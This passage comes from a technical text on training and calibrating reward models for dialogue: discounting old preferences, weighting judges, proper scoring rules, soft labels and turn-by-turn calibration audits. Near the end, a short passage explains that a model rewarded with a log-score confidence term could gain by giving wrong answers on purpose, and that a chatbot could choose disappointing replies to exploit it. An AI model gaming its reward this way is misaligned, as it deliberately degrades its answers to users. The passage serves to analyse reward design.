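The advantage reached 20 points with sudden changes, and the method matched ordinary DPO when there was no drift. In the survey test, adding the date to each prompt made no meaningful difference. The model had to predict preferences for a date that was not in its training data, so it may have been unable to use the new number.

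On the third dataset, Son and colleagues set $\gamma$ for sudden changes with a formula that used the time of the change. The formula would give about 0.76 for a change at step 81 of 100, for example, and about 0.91 for a change at step 51. This gave the method some help, since a developer rarely knows when preferences changed, or whether they did. But Son and colleagues used 0.95 throughout on the second dataset, and the small test suggests that a rough choice is often good enough.

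##### What the bound on drift assumes

Their theory covers policies that depend on $d$ numerical features through a linear score. It assumes a known limit $B$ on how far the parameters $\theta^*$ of the best policy move in total:

$$\sum_{t=1}^{D-1}\lVert\theta^*_{t+1}-\theta^*_t\rVert\le B.$$

The parameters may move steadily or all at once, provided the total stays within $B$. The recommended discount is $\gamma=1-\sqrt{B/(dD)}$. With 8 features, 100 steps and a limit of 2, it comes to 0.95. Under further assumptions about the data, including that every period supplies enough judgements, the expected reward lost compared with the best current policy is at most of the order of

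$$d\,B^{1/2}\,n^{-1/4},$$

where $n$ is the number of judgements and logarithmic factors are left out. Halving this bound takes sixteen times as much data if $B$ stays fixed. If $B$ grows faster than $\sqrt n$, the bound gets worse as data accumulate. The theory takes $B$ as given and offers no way to measure it from the judgements, so it explains why discounting can work but doesn't tell a developer how much to discount.

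#### Turn number is not a date

In all these experiments, time means calendar time. Replacing the date with the turn number would discount judgements from early in a conversation, but Son and colleagues didn't test that, and their argument doesn't carry over easily. A judgement from two years ago may describe preferences that nobody holds any more, whereas a judgement at turn 1 describes what people want at turn 1, and future conversations will also have first turns. Discounting those judgements would make the reward model less reliable at scoring openings.

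A reward model that reads the history can follow users who change what they want, but it needs good data from every stage of the conversation. Discounting judgements by turn number makes more sense if the model will only score late replies or doesn't read the history. Even then, the developer should compare the discount with equal weights on held-out conversations.

Judgements can also go out of date because the policy has changed, even if people haven't. A comparison between two clumsy replies is of little use for choosing between a better policy's replies. *Does Expert Supervision Improve Text-to-Speech?* (2026) describes weighted preference optimization (WPO) as multiplying each pair's DPO loss by a weight that depends on the current policy. WPO treats that weight as a constant when updating the policy, because otherwise training could lower the loss by shrinking the weights of difficult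 pairs instead of learning from them.

#### Strength of preference

Sample weights can also reflect how strongly judges prefer a response. If eight judges slightly prefer A and two strongly prefer B, the unweighted margin is 1.39 in A's favour. If a strong preference counts four times as much as a slight one, both sides have a total weight of 8 and the margin is zero. This weighting may be right if the two judges spotted a dangerous error, but the model then predicts a 50% chance that a judge will choose A when the real figure is 80%. This distortion matters if anyone uses the score as a probability.

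Zhao, Bai and Zhao (2025), in *GFRIEND*, weight pairs by strength, but they measure the strength in a model's output. They have a language model judge the same pair of replies several times and explain its reasoning. Each explanation gets a level: 2 or 1 if the verdict was right, and −1 or −2 if it was wrong. The larger numbers are for explanations whose text the model found more predictable, a sign of confidence. Training then compares right explanations with wrong ones, using the weight

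$$v=\log\big(1+e^{\alpha|g^+-g^-|}\big),$$

where $g^+$ and $g^-$ are the two levels. With $\alpha=1$, a confident right answer paired with a confident wrong one has a weight of about 4.0, and two hesitant answers have a weight of about 2.1.

Zhao and colleagues report that their system, using 3,000 comparisons from a public preference dataset, performs about as well as models trained on large datasets. The system also turns each comparison into many training pairs, so this result can't be attributed to the weights alone. Confidence in the wording of an explanation is also a poor measure of how strongly people hold a preference. A model can explain a trivial formatting preference fluently but struggle to explain a serious medical error.

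Human ratings of strength avoid that problem, but people use the scale differently, and someone who calls every preference "much better" would get extra influence. Dividing each person's weights by that person's average removes this advantage. In the repeated comparisons of chatbot replies discussed earlier, people seemed more likely to repeat strong preferences than slight ones, which gives some reason to trust strong preferences more. But discarding slight preferences would leave the model with few examples of close calls, and it might then predict large margins for replies that people find about equal.

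#### Reliability of judges

Suppose half the judges choose A 80% of the time and the other half toss a coin. A then gets 65% of the unweighted votes. Giving the coin-tossers' votes a weight of 0.2 raises A's share to 75%, much closer to the attentive judges' 80%. A sample weight only reduces the influence of a noisy vote, but the noise model with a separate $\lambda_k$ for each judge describes how the noise arose, so it can set $\lambda_k$ to zero for a coin-tosser and recover the full 80%.

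Both methods depend on identifying the right judges. Smith and colleagues used two rules, neither of which penalises a worker for disagreeing with others. They in effect gave a weight of zero to workers who failed their quality checks, removing them from every type of evaluation so that the types stayed comparable. They also limited how many conversations each worker could contribute, so that no single person's taste could dominate.

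Weighting judges by their agreement with the majority would be much riskier. If 80% of people always prefer A and 20% always prefer B, this rule gives the second group less weight even though everyone is consistent. Chu and colleagues warn against ignoring minority opinions, since users sided with the outvoted annotator in about a third of split decisions. They also examined 33 conversations in which the user's and annotators' ratings were at least two grades apart. The user was less satisfied than the annotators in 29 of them, most often because the replies were too short to be useful. When annotators discussed their disagreements, one who had given a lone low rating was also more likely to persuade the others than one who had given a lone high rating. A judge who gives unusually low ratings may therefore have noticed the same problem as the user.

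Repeated items are a fairer basis for reliability weights, but 20 repeats give only a very rough measure of one person's consistency. A developer should keep each judge's weight close to the average unless there is plenty of evidence for moving it. The developer should also check which prompts, languages and opinions lose influence, because the judges with low weights may have judged the hardest material.

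### Choosing weights by cause

A developer can test any weighting scheme on held-out judgements that resemble the intended use. The developer should test a discount on older judgements on the most recent ones, weighted equally, and test turn weights on comparisons of whole conversations, and should keep equal weights unless the alternative predicts the held-out judgements better. The table assumes that the developer has already investigated why the judgements disagree.

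| Diagnosed cause | Turn weights | Sample weights |
|---|---|---|
| Unknown, or too few judgements to tell | Equal | Equal |
| The result becomes clear only at the end | Fit to judgements of whole conversations | Equal |
| The last turn affects immediate ratings but not those given a day later | Fit to the later ratings | Favour the later ratings |
| A reply's value depends on earlier turns | Equal, with the full history as input | Equal |
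| Users change what they want during the conversation | Equal, with the full history as input | Equal, without a discount for early turns |
| Preferences drift over months or years | No change | Discount by age |
| Some judges are careless | No change | Reduce, based on repeats and quality checks |
| Consistent judges have different tastes | No change | Equal, or matched to the intended users |
| A few people care much more than the rest | No change | By stated strength, if predicting votes is not the aim |

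## Proper scoring rules for predicted preferences

A trained reward model predicts how likely a judge is to prefer one reply or conversation to another. Developers usually test these predictions by their accuracy, the share of comparisons in which the judge picked the item the model scored higher. Accuracy is informative when judges nearly always agree, but a poor test when they split 60 to 40.

Suppose 60% of judges prefer reply A to reply B. A reward model that gives A a probability of 51% is right 60% of the time, and so is one that gives A 99%, because accuracy depends only on which reply gets the higher probability. The difference matters when a developer adds up the margins of several turns. At turn 2 of the refund example, 60% of judges preferred A's reply, a margin of 0.41. A prediction of 99% would mean a margin of 4.6, and the sum of the three turn margins would give A a 98% chance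 of winning the whole conversation, although only 30% of judges preferred A overall. The model's accuracy on the three turns would be the same as with the correct margins.

Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*, call accuracy ill-suited to models that should reproduce how people's votes divide. A better score has to use the predicted probability itself, but some scores of this kind encourage exaggeration. Take the absolute gap between the prediction $q$ and the outcome, which is 1 if the judge picks A and 0 otherwise. With 60% of judges preferring A, the average gap is

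$$0.6(1-q)+0.4q=0.6-0.2q.$$

Predicting the true share, 0.6, gives an average gap of 0.48. Predicting certainty gives 0.40, which looks better although it is wrong.

### Two proper scores

Let $p$ be the true share of judges who prefer A, $q$ the predicted probability, and $a$ the outcome of one vote (1 or 0). A scoring rule $S(q,a)$, with lower values better, is proper if no prediction beats the truth on average:

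$$p\,S(p,1)+(1-p)\,S(p,0)\;\le\;p\,S(q,1)+(1-p)\,S(q,0)\qquad\text{for all } p \text{ and } q.$$

A scoring rule is strictly proper if predicting the true probability gives a better expected score than any other prediction. Counting wrong predictions is proper but not strictly proper, because when the true probability is 0.6, predicting 0.99 scores as well as predicting 0.6.

The Brier score is the squared gap, $(q-a)^2$. Its expected value is

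$$p(1-q)^2+(1-p)q^2=p-2pq+q^2=p(1-p)+(q-p)^2.$$

The prediction has no effect on $p(1-p)$, and $(q-p)^2$ is zero only when $q=p$. The Brier score is therefore strictly proper.

The log score is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to what happened. Its expected value and the derivative are

$$L(q)=-p\ln q-(1-p)\ln(1-q),\qquad L'(q)=\frac{q-p}{q(1-q)}.$$

The derivative is negative when $q$ is below $p$ and positive when $q$ is above it, so the minimum is at $q=p$ and nowhere else. The expected score also splits in two, as the Brier score does:

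$$L(q)=\underbrace{-p\ln p-(1-p)\ln(1-p)}_{\text{floor}}+\underbrace{p\ln\frac{p}{q}+(1-p)\ln\frac{1-p}{1-q}}_{\text{cost of a wrong prediction}}.$$

The cost is a Kullback–Leibler divergence, the same measure that keeps a policy close to its starting model.

A Bradley–Terry reward model predicts that A is preferred with probability $q=\sigma(m)$, where $m$ is A's score minus B's. Since $1-\sigma(m)=\sigma(-m)$, its log score is $-\ln\sigma(m)$ after a vote for A and $-\ln\sigma(-m)$ after a vote for B. In both cases $\sigma$ is applied to the winner's score minus the loser's, so the log score is the usual training loss. Standard reward modelling therefore already uses a strictly proper scoring rule. The predicted probabilities can still be poor, because the data may be scarce or the model may be unable to represent the true vote shares, as when majority preferences form a cycle.

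*Minimal Superior Penalties* (Ahmadian, 2026) notes that when there are more than two possible outcomes, as when judges can also answer "about the same", the Brier and log scores can both rate a forecast that favours the wrong outcome above one that favours the right outcome. Suppose a judge picks A. One model gave A 40%, a tie 30% and B 30%, so it favoured the right outcome. Another gave A 49%, a tie 51% and B 0%, so it favoured the wrong one. The Brier score, which sums the squared errors over the three outcomes, is 0.54 for the first forecast and 0.52 for the second, and lower is better. Ahmadian adds a penalty for favouring the wrong outcome, intended for choosing which version of a classifier to keep. A developer who wants good probabilities has less reason to add one, since the second model gave more probability to what happened.

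### The refund example

Ten judges compared the two refund conversations, and three preferred A. Suppose 30% of all judges would prefer A. Different turn weights led to different predictions, and the table shows the score for each, along with the score for a prediction of 50%.

| Prediction for A | Where it comes from | Accuracy | Expected Brier score | Expected log score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | The true share | 70% | 0.210 | 0.611 |
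| 0.40 | Equal turn weights | 70% | 0.220 | 0.632 |
| 0.16 | Late turns count more | 70% | 0.229 | 0.670 |
| 0.50 | No information | 50% | 0.250 | 0.693 |
| 0.74 | Early turns count more | 30% | 0.403 | 1.031 |

The predictions 0.40 and 0.16 have the same accuracy but get different values under both scores. Favouring early turns is also worse here, by both scores, than making no prediction.

However, ten votes are too few to show that equal weights predict better than late weights. The prediction of 0.16 would have the better Brier score if the true share were below about 28%, and a share that low is consistent with the ten votes. A developer would need about 900 votes with this split for the expected difference in log score to reach twice its standard error.

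### The part no model can remove

If 30% of judges prefer a response, a model that correctly predicts 0.30 still has an expected Brier score of 0.210. This minimum is $p(1-p)$, the variance of a single vote, where $p$ is the share of judges who prefer the response. It reflects disagreement among the judges, so more training data or a larger network can't lower it. It is highest, at 0.25, when judges divide evenly.

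Floors vary from turn to turn, so raw scores are hard to compare across turns. In the refund example, 80%, 60% and 10% of judges preferred A's replies at the three turns. A model that predicted all three shares perfectly would have Brier scores of 0.16, 0.24 and 0.09. It would seem to do worst at turn 2 and best at turn 3, although it made no errors. Comparing two models on the same votes avoids this problem because the floor is the same for both.

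The floor also depends on the model's input, so the loss is irreducible only relative to that input. If 30% of judges always preferred A and the rest always preferred B, a model given each judge's identity could predict every vote, and its floor would be zero.

Several votes on the same comparison make the floor smaller and measurable. Halpern and colleagues prove that if a developer scores a prediction against the share $s$ of $n$ randomly chosen judges, the expected squared gap is

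$$\mathbb{E}\big[(q-s)^2\big]=(q-p)^2+\frac{p(1-p)}{n}.$$

When $p=0.3$, going from one judge to ten lowers the floor from 0.210 to 0.021, while the penalty for a wrong prediction stays the same. A developer who doesn't know $p$ can estimate the floor as $s(1-s)/(n-1)$ and subtract its average over many comparisons. This requires at least two votes per comparison, because the formula divides by zero when $n=1$.

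### Soft labels

A model trained only on the majority's choice learns to predict how often a majority of judges prefers a reply, which differs from the share of people who prefer it. When people split 60 to 40, a majority of three randomly chosen judges picks the more popular reply 65% of the time, and a majority of eleven picks it 75% of the time. Using more judges per comparison would therefore make the model's predictions more exaggerated.

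The alternative is a soft label, the share $s$ of judges who preferred A. The loss and its derivative are

$$\mathcal{L}(m)=-s\ln\sigma(m)-(1-s)\ln\sigma(-m),\qquad \mathcal{L}'(m)=\sigma(m)-s.$$

Training adjusts the margin until the predicted probability equals the share. This loss is the average of the losses for the individual votes, so a developer could keep each vote as a separate example without changing the optimum. *Same Target, Different Basins* (2026) shows that drawing one vote at random for each example in every pass through the data also gives the same expected objective. In its image classification tests, this method did better than soft labels when each image had only a few votes and equally well when all the votes were available, so methods with the same optimum can still perform differently in practice.

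*Metric-Dependent Annotation Saturation for Learning from Label Distributions* (Kohli, 2026) tested soft labels, which record the share of votes for each answer, on 3,113 pairs of sentences. For each pair, 100 people had judged whether the first sentence implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. When predicting how these votes were split on unseen pairs, a model trained on majority labels had a Brier score of 0.118, while one trained on soft labels had 0.079 (lower is better). Kohli also tried label smoothing, which makes every majority label a little less certain by the same amount and needs no extra votes. The best smoothed model scored 0.095.

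Smoothing helped because it made the model less confident overall, but it gave no information about which items people disputed. The correlation between the model's uncertainty and people's disagreement was 0.64 with soft labels, between 0.45 and 0.49 with smoothing, and 0.49 with majority labels alone.

Kohli then gave the model fewer votes per item. With three votes, it achieved 81% of the possible improvement in matching people's shares, measured by Kullback–Leibler divergence, but only 51% of the improvement in recognising disputed items. With 20 votes, the figures were 94% and 89%. The task wasn't about preferences, so the numbers may not carry over to dialogue, but a developer who wants to know which turns divide people will probably need more than the three to five votes per comparison common in preference datasets.

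Soft labels don't always work better than hard ones. In *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (2025), hard labels did much better once the researchers had filtered the data. The soft labels estimated how often a step in a solution led to a correct answer, based on only eight attempts to finish it, so a correct step could get a low label because later attempts went wrong. A mathematical step is either right or wrong, so a hard label describes it better. A 60–40 split among judges is different because there is no underlying fact about which reply people really prefer.

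### Calibration and resolution

A poor Brier score can mean that the probabilities are too high or too low, or that the model can't tell one comparison from another. A standard formula separates the two problems. Sort $N$ votes into groups with the same prediction. Group $j$ has $n_j$ votes and prediction $q_j$, A wins a share $\bar a_j$ of its votes, and A's share of all the votes is $\bar a$. Then

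$$\text{Brier}=\underbrace{\frac1N\sum_j n_j(q_j-\bar a_j)^2}_{\text{calibration error}}-\underbrace{\frac1N\sum_j n_j(\bar a_j-\bar a)^2}_{\text{resolution}}+\underbrace{\bar a(1-\bar a)}_{\text{uncertainty}}.$$

A good model has low calibration error and high resolution. For example, suppose chatbot A wins 80% of votes at the first turn and 40% at the third, with the same number of votes at each.

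| Predictions for turns 1 and 3 | Calibration error | Resolution | Uncertainty | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 and 0.6 | 0 | 0 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| 0.9 and 0.3 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.24 | 0.21 |
| 0.8 and 0.4 | 0 | 0.04 | 0.24 | 0.20 |

The model that always predicts 0.6 is perfectly calibrated but has the worst score, because it does not distinguish between the two turns. A developer who checked only calibration would choose it over the model whose predictions are slightly exaggerated but reflect that A does worse at turn 3.

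In this example, only 0.20 of the 0.24 uncertainty term is irreducible, though the whole term is often called that. The 0.20 is the average of $0.8\times0.2$ and $0.4\times0.6$, and it comes from judges disagreeing within each turn. The other 0.04 comes from differences between the turns, which a good model can predict.

In most preference datasets, the choice of which reply counts as A is arbitrary, so two developers could report different resolutions for the same model. Counting every comparison once in each order prevents this by making $\bar a$ equal to 0.5 and the uncertainty 0.25. In the example, resolution then becomes 0.05, and the best Brier score is still 0.20.

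Kohli used a version of this formula that scores predictions against vote shares instead of single votes. Soft labels reduced the calibration error from 0.033 to 0.005 and raised resolution from 0.160 to 0.171. Smoothing lowered the calibration error to 0.012 but left resolution almost unchanged at 0.161. In this version, the uncertainty term, 0.247, measures how much the vote shares vary between items, although Kohli describes it as irreducible human disagreement. A model that predicted every share exactly would have a Brier score of zero.

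### What weights do to the probabilities

Sample weights can change the probability that a proper score rewards. Suppose a vote for A has weight $w_1$ and a vote for B has weight $w_0$. The expected log loss is then

$$-w_1p\ln q-w_0(1-p)\ln(1-q),$$

and setting its derivative to zero gives

$$q^*=\frac{w_1p}{w_1p+w_0(1-p)}.$$

The weighted Brier score has the same optimum. Doubling the weight of votes for A turns a true share of 0.60 into a prediction of $1.2/1.6=0.75$. The weights add $\ln(w_1/w_0)$, here 0.69, to the margin of every comparison. If the ratio is known and constant, a developer can subtract this amount from the predicted margin to recover 0.60.

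Developers can unintentionally give one side's votes more weight. Weighting by strength of preference does this whenever the people on one side feel more strongly. Dividing by the length of the conversation can do it too, because the length can depend on what happens after the vote. Suppose that judges split evenly between A and B, the conversation continues from whichever reply won, and it lasts two more turns after a vote for A but four after a vote for B. If each comparison is weighted by one divided by that number of turns, votes for A count twice as much, and the model would learn that 67% of judges prefer A.

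In general, if $v$ is the weight of a vote, the best prediction for a given input $x$ is

$$q^*(x)=\frac{\mathbb{E}[v\,a\mid x]}{\mathbb{E}[v\mid x]}.$$

If the input determines the weight, $v$ cancels and $q^*=p$. A weight based on the turn number meets this condition when the model sees the whole history. *Overcoming State Inertia* (2025), for example, multiplies its preference loss for dialogue by a weight that depends on the turn's position. The weight doesn't depend on which reply won, so the score stays proper.

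Such weights still affect the predictions of a model that can't fit every turn. Suppose 80% of judges prefer the short reply at turn 1 and 40% prefer it at turn 6, but the model doesn't receive the history and has to predict one number for both. With equal weights it learns 0.6. Tripling the weight of turn 6 moves the prediction to 0.5, which is closer to the true rate at turn 6 and further from it at turn 1. A model that could distinguish the turns would learn 0.8 and 0.4 under either weighting, given enough data.

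### Keeping disagreement visible

Even a well-calibrated probability gives little information about why judges are divided. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, point out that a Bradley–Terry model can represent disagreement only by shrinking the margin. It gives a margin of zero both to two replies that everybody finds equally good and to two replies that half the judges love and the other half hate.

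One remedy is to give each reply a mean score $r$ and a standard deviation $s$, so that judges' opinions of it can be close together or far apart:

$$P(A\succ B)=\Phi\left(\frac{r_A-r_B}{\sqrt{s_A^2+s_B^2}}\right).$$

Here $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. Comparisons alone can't determine both the means and the standard deviations, because doubling all of them leaves the probabilities the same. Fang and colleagues therefore add labels that indicate whether a reply clears a low and a high quality threshold. If a reply clears a threshold of −1 in 84% of cases and a threshold of 1 in 50%, its mean must be 1 and its standard deviation 2.

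Fang and colleagues report better reward models and policies on four datasets with divided preferences. But preference datasets rarely include quality labels, so they generated the labels with other reward models or language models. The estimated spread may therefore partly reflect how those models rate quality.

#### Pairwise calibrated rewards

Halpern and colleagues use several reward models at once. Each one always votes for the reply it scores higher, and each vote has a weight $\alpha_j$. The ensemble is pairwise calibrated if, for every pair of replies, the weighted share of models that prefer A equals the share of people who do. The predicted share and the average error are

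$$\hat p=\sum_{j=1}^{k}\alpha_j\,\mathbf 1\big[r_j(x,y_A)>r_j(x,y_B)\big],\qquad \text{error}=\mathbb{E}\big[(\hat p-p)^2\big].$$

The symbol $\mathbf 1$ equals 1 if the condition in brackets holds and 0 otherwise.

A small ensemble can be enough in principle. If a developer could copy the preferences of $k$ randomly chosen people, the expected error would be the average of $p(1-p)/k$, which is at most $1/(4k)$. Twenty-five reward models would keep the expected error to at most 0.01, regardless of the population's size. In practice, nobody can observe a person's complete preferences, and Halpern and colleagues prove that finding a perfectly calibrated ensemble is computationally hard even for a single prompt.

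The practical method builds the ensemble one model at a time. It fits the first reward model to the soft labels, using squared error, and fits each later model to the gap between the vote shares and the ensemble's current prediction. After adding each later model, it recalculates all the weights. The experiments used ensembles of eight models, starting from Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters, on four datasets of single replies or summaries. In one dataset, PersonalLLM, the votes came from other reward models instead of people.

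Even ensembles of two to four models matched the vote shares better than any single model that gives one side all the probability, but that baseline is easy to beat. On a 60–40 split, a model that gives the majority side a probability of 1 has a squared error of 0.16, while an ordinary Bradley–Terry model could predict 0.6 and have no error. The experiment doesn't compare the ensembles with Bradley–Terry probabilities, so it doesn't show that several models predict votes better than one.

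Unlike a single score, an ensemble with one reward model for each of the three judges in the burn example would reproduce their cycle of 67–33 votes exactly. It also lets a developer train a separate policy on each reward model, so that one chatbot gives brief answers and another detailed ones. This could be useful in conversations, where someone who wants brevity at the first turn probably wants it at the fourth too. Halpern and colleagues didn't test whether their reward models keep such tastes separate from turn to turn. They warn that many different ensembles fit the same votes, so the individual models needn't correspond to real groups of people.

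### Brier or log score for training?

Strictly proper scores have the same best prediction but assign different penalties to other predictions. Suppose a predicted preference share is too high by 0.05. The Brier score adds a penalty of 0.0025 whatever the true share is. The log score adds about 0.005 when the true share is 0.50 and about 0.017 when it is 0.05. The log score therefore puts more emphasis on predicting near-unanimous preferences correctly.

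The scores also push the margin with different force:

$$\frac{dL_{\log}}{dm}=q-p,\qquad \frac{dL_{\text{Brier}}}{dm}=2q(1-q)(q-p).$$

If a reward model predicts 0.99 when the true share is 0.30, the log score pushes the margin down about 50 times as hard as the Brier score does. Training with the Brier score can therefore be slow to correct confident errors. This weaker push could help if the confident prediction is right and the recorded vote is a mistake.

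*How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* (Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues, August 2026) is the most direct recent comparison of proper scores as training rewards. The open-weight language model GPT-OSS-120B learned to forecast news events by reasoning in text and stating a probability, which was rewarded using one of five proper scores. It was trained on 7,076 questions and tested on another 965. The researchers later repeated the Brier and log versions three times each. The calibration error in the table is the average gap between predicted and observed frequencies after sorting the forecasts into ten groups. Lower is better in every column.

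| Training reward | Brier score | Log score | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 0.186 | 0.559 | 0.110 |
| Log score, first run | 0.1653 | 0.513 | 0.043 |
| Brier score, first run | 0.1648 | 0.519 | 0.057 |
| Log score, average of three repeats | 0.1651 | 0.513 | 0.043 |
| Brier score, average of three repeats | 0.1662 | 0.524 | 0.066 |

Training with either score helped far more than choosing one over the other. In the first run, each model was best on the score it had trained on, but the Brier model's tiny lead disappeared in the repeats. The log model's lead was more stable, since all three of its repeats had better log scores than any of the Brier repeats. The researchers limited probabilities to between 0.001 and 0.999, which reduced the log score's largest penalties.

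In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) trained classifiers to predict whether a language model's answers were correct, which is closer to fitting a reward model. Classifiers trained with the log and Brier scores did almost equally well on the kinds of question used in training. On other kinds, the log score gave better classifiers when the training questions were factual (Brier scores of 0.27 versus 0.32), and the Brier score gave better ones when they were mathematical (0.28 versus 0.34).

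Neither study concerns dialogue preferences, and neither gives a strong reason to abandon the usual Bradley–Terry loss. The choice matters more when the same model produces an answer and predicts whether it will succeed. The main method of Damani and colleagues rewards a model with 1 point for a correct answer, minus the Brier score of its stated confidence. If an answer has a probability $p$ of being correct and the model states this honestly, its expected reward is

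$$p-p(1-p)=p^2,$$

so better answers always earn more. With the log score, an answer that has an even chance of being right earns $0.5-0.693=-0.193$ on average. An answer that is certainly wrong, given with zero confidence, earns 0. The model would do better to give the wrong answer on purpose.

Increasing the reward for correct answers makes this problem rarer but can't eliminate it, because the log score has no upper limit. On a set of factual questions, the model trained with the Brier score had a calibration error of 0.03, compared with 0.37 for a model trained on correctness alone. Their accuracy was almost the same, at 62.1% and 63.0%. A reward model that only predicts recorded votes can't exploit the log score, because it doesn't choose the replies. A chatbot rewarded both for satisfying users and for predicting their satisfaction could exploit it by giving replies that were sure to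 disappoint.

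## Checking and correcting a reward model's probabilities turn by turn

A proper score averaged over a whole dataset can hide large errors at particular turns. Suppose judges compare a short reply with a long one at every turn. Early in the conversation, 90% prefer the short reply, but later only 30% do. A reward model that ignores the history might predict 60% every time. If the dataset has equally many early and late judgements, the short reply wins 60% of all votes, as predicted.

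| Turns | Share preferring the short reply | Prediction | Gap | Best possible Brier score | Model's Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.09 | 0.18 |
| Late | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.21 | 0.30 |
| All | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0 | 0.15 | 0.24 |

The overall gap is zero, although the model is wrong by 30 points at every turn. The error adds 0.09 to the Brier score, but a developer who sees only the total of 0.24 can't tell how much of it comes from bad predictions and how much from divided judges.

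*Calibrated Preference Learning* (Thies, Bengs and colleagues, 2026) gives a similar example about the weather. Two kinds of forecast both put the chance of rain at 30% and look perfectly calibrated when pooled, but it rains on 20% of days after one kind and 40% after the other.

### An audit by turn number

A developer can look for such errors as follows:

1. Set aside whole conversations before training. If the reward model trains on turn 5 of a conversation and the test includes turn 6, it has already seen most of the test history. Conversations that branch from the same opening message should also stay together.
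2. Get votes from at least two judges on each held-out comparison, or on a random sample of comparisons from each part of the conversation.
3. Enter every pair in both orders, A against B and B against A.
4. Compute the Brier and log scores at each turn number. Late turns are often rare, so it may be necessary to group them, for example into turns 1–2, 3–5 and 6 onwards. Choose the groups before looking at the results.
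5. Estimate the best score that any model could get in each group, and subtract it from the model's score.
6. Resample whole conversations to get error bars.

Preference datasets usually list the winning reply first. If the developer kept that order, the first reply would win 100% of the time, and a correct prediction of 80% would look far too low. *RewardUQ* (2026), a comparison of methods for measuring uncertainty in reward models, therefore includes each pair in both orders. With a Bradley–Terry model, the prediction for the swapped pair is one minus the original. An AI judge that reads both replies together may give inconsistent answers when their order is swapped, so the developer has to run it both ways and average the results. Kargi and Salinas (2026) did this with eight AI judges in *From Uncertain Judgments to Calibrated Rankings*.

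For the Brier score, the limit in step 5 is easy to estimate. If a share $p$ of judges prefers A, two randomly chosen judges disagree with probability $2p(1-p)$, which is twice the lowest expected Brier score. The limit is therefore half the rate of disagreement. An invented audit shows how this changes the picture:

| Turns | Two judges disagree | Limit | Model's Brier score | Excess | Typical error in the probability |
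|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | 30% | 0.15 | 0.17 | 0.02 | 14 points |
| 3–5 | 40% | 0.20 | 0.21 | 0.01 | 10 points |
| 6 onwards | 44% | 0.22 | 0.26 | 0.04 | 20 points |

The last column is the square root of the excess. The model's probabilities are most accurate at turns 3–5, although its raw score is best at turns 1–2, where judges disagree less. From turn 6 onwards, its raw score is worse than the 0.25 it would get by always predicting 50%.

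If the model's input identifies the judge, the limit is instead half the rate at which the same judge answers a repeated comparison differently.

To calculate error bars, the developer randomly draws conversations with replacement until the sample is as large as the test set, then recomputes every score. The developer repeats this about 1,000 times and takes the middle 95% of each score's results as its interval. Drawing individual comparisons instead would make the interval too narrow, because errors in the same conversation tend to be correlated. With 200 conversations of five comparisons each and a correlation of 0.3 between errors in the same conversation, the 1,000 comparisons carry about as much information as 455 independent ones. Resampling conversations also prevents the reversed pairs from counting as extra evidence. Lyu, Do and Pergola (2026) resampled groups of related examples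 for the same reason in *Human-Residual Steering*, a study of AI judges.

A worse score at late turns may only reflect which conversations last that long. Comparing turn 1 with turn 8 only in conversations that reached turn 8 removes this effect.

### Expected calibration error

Researchers often report calibration as a single number, the expected calibration error (ECE). They sort the predictions into $B$ bins, such as 0–10%, 10–20% and so on, and compare the average prediction in each bin with how often the predicted reply won:

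$$\text{ECE}=\sum_{b=1}^{B}\frac{n_b}{N}\,\big|\bar q_b-\bar a_b\big|.$$

Here $n_b$ is the number of predictions in bin $b$, $N$ is the total, $\bar q_b$ is the average prediction, and $\bar a_b$ is the share of wins. If a model predicts 70% for half the pairs and 90% for the rest, and the actual shares are 60% and 85%, its ECE is the average of 0.10 and 0.05, or 0.075.

The expected calibration error (ECE) depends on the bins. Suppose a model predicts 52% for some pairs when the true share is 62%, and 58% for equally many others when the true share is 48%. If both predictions fall into a bin from 50% to 60%, the average prediction and the average outcome are both 55%, so the ECE is 0. With narrower bins that separate the two predictions, the ECE is 0.10.

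Measured calibration error also depends on how the bins are weighted. In *Know What You Don't Know*, Park, Greenewald and colleagues (2025) corrected a reward model for mathematical reasoning. For solutions by one language model, the ECE fell from 0.098 to 0.086, but a version that counts every bin equally rose from 0.098 to 0.123. ECE should accompany the Brier or log score rather than replace it, because a model that always predicts the average can have no calibration error, as in the earlier two-turn example.

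When judges disagree, recording only the majority's choice makes expected calibration error (ECE) misleading. Suppose that 60% of judges prefer A in every comparison, so the majority label is always A. A model that correctly predicts 60% then has an ECE of 0.40, while a model that always predicts 100% has an ECE of 0. In the simulations in Leznik's *Soft Mean Expected Calibration Error (SMECE)* (2026), a perfect model's ECE against such labels settled at about 0.115, however much data there was. Leznik proposes comparing the average prediction in each bin with the average vote share. Using the individual votes as outcomes also works, because their average approaches the true share as votes accumulate.

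With few votes, even a perfectly calibrated model has an ECE above zero. If judges are almost evenly divided and each bin holds 100 independent votes, chance alone produces an average gap of about 0.04. With 1,000 votes per bin, it is about 0.013. Late turns usually have fewer votes, so their ECE tends to be higher even if the model is equally well calibrated at every turn. To allow for this, a developer can generate artificial votes from the model's own probabilities, with as many at each turn as in the real data. The ECE on these votes shows what a perfectly calibrated model would get.

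### What researchers have measured

Most available calibration results for reward models come from single replies. *RewardUQ* tested four kinds of reward model, built on language models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters. Their ECE on RewardBench was typically below 0.10. The researchers had chosen these models partly for their calibration, by first ruling out settings with an ECE above 0.05 on a separate validation set. RewardBench also records only one winner for each pair, so the result doesn't show how well the models predict divided votes.

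These models also give each score a range that reflects how much data supports it. If A's score could lie between 0.5 and 1.5 and B's between −0.5 and 0.5, the margin could be anything from 0 to 2, and A's chance of being preferred anything from 50% to 88%. These ranges could be useful at late turns, where training data is scarce, but *RewardUQ* doesn't report results by turn.

One common way to get the range is to train several reward models and see how much their scores differ. This can be misleading because the Bradley–Terry formula uses only the difference between two replies' scores. If one model scores two replies 3 and 2 and another scores them 1 and 0, both predict a margin of 1, but each reply's score seems very uncertain. *RewardUQ* reduces the problem by pulling the sum of the two scores in each training pair towards zero. In a conversation, the history bonus could cause the same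 false uncertainty.

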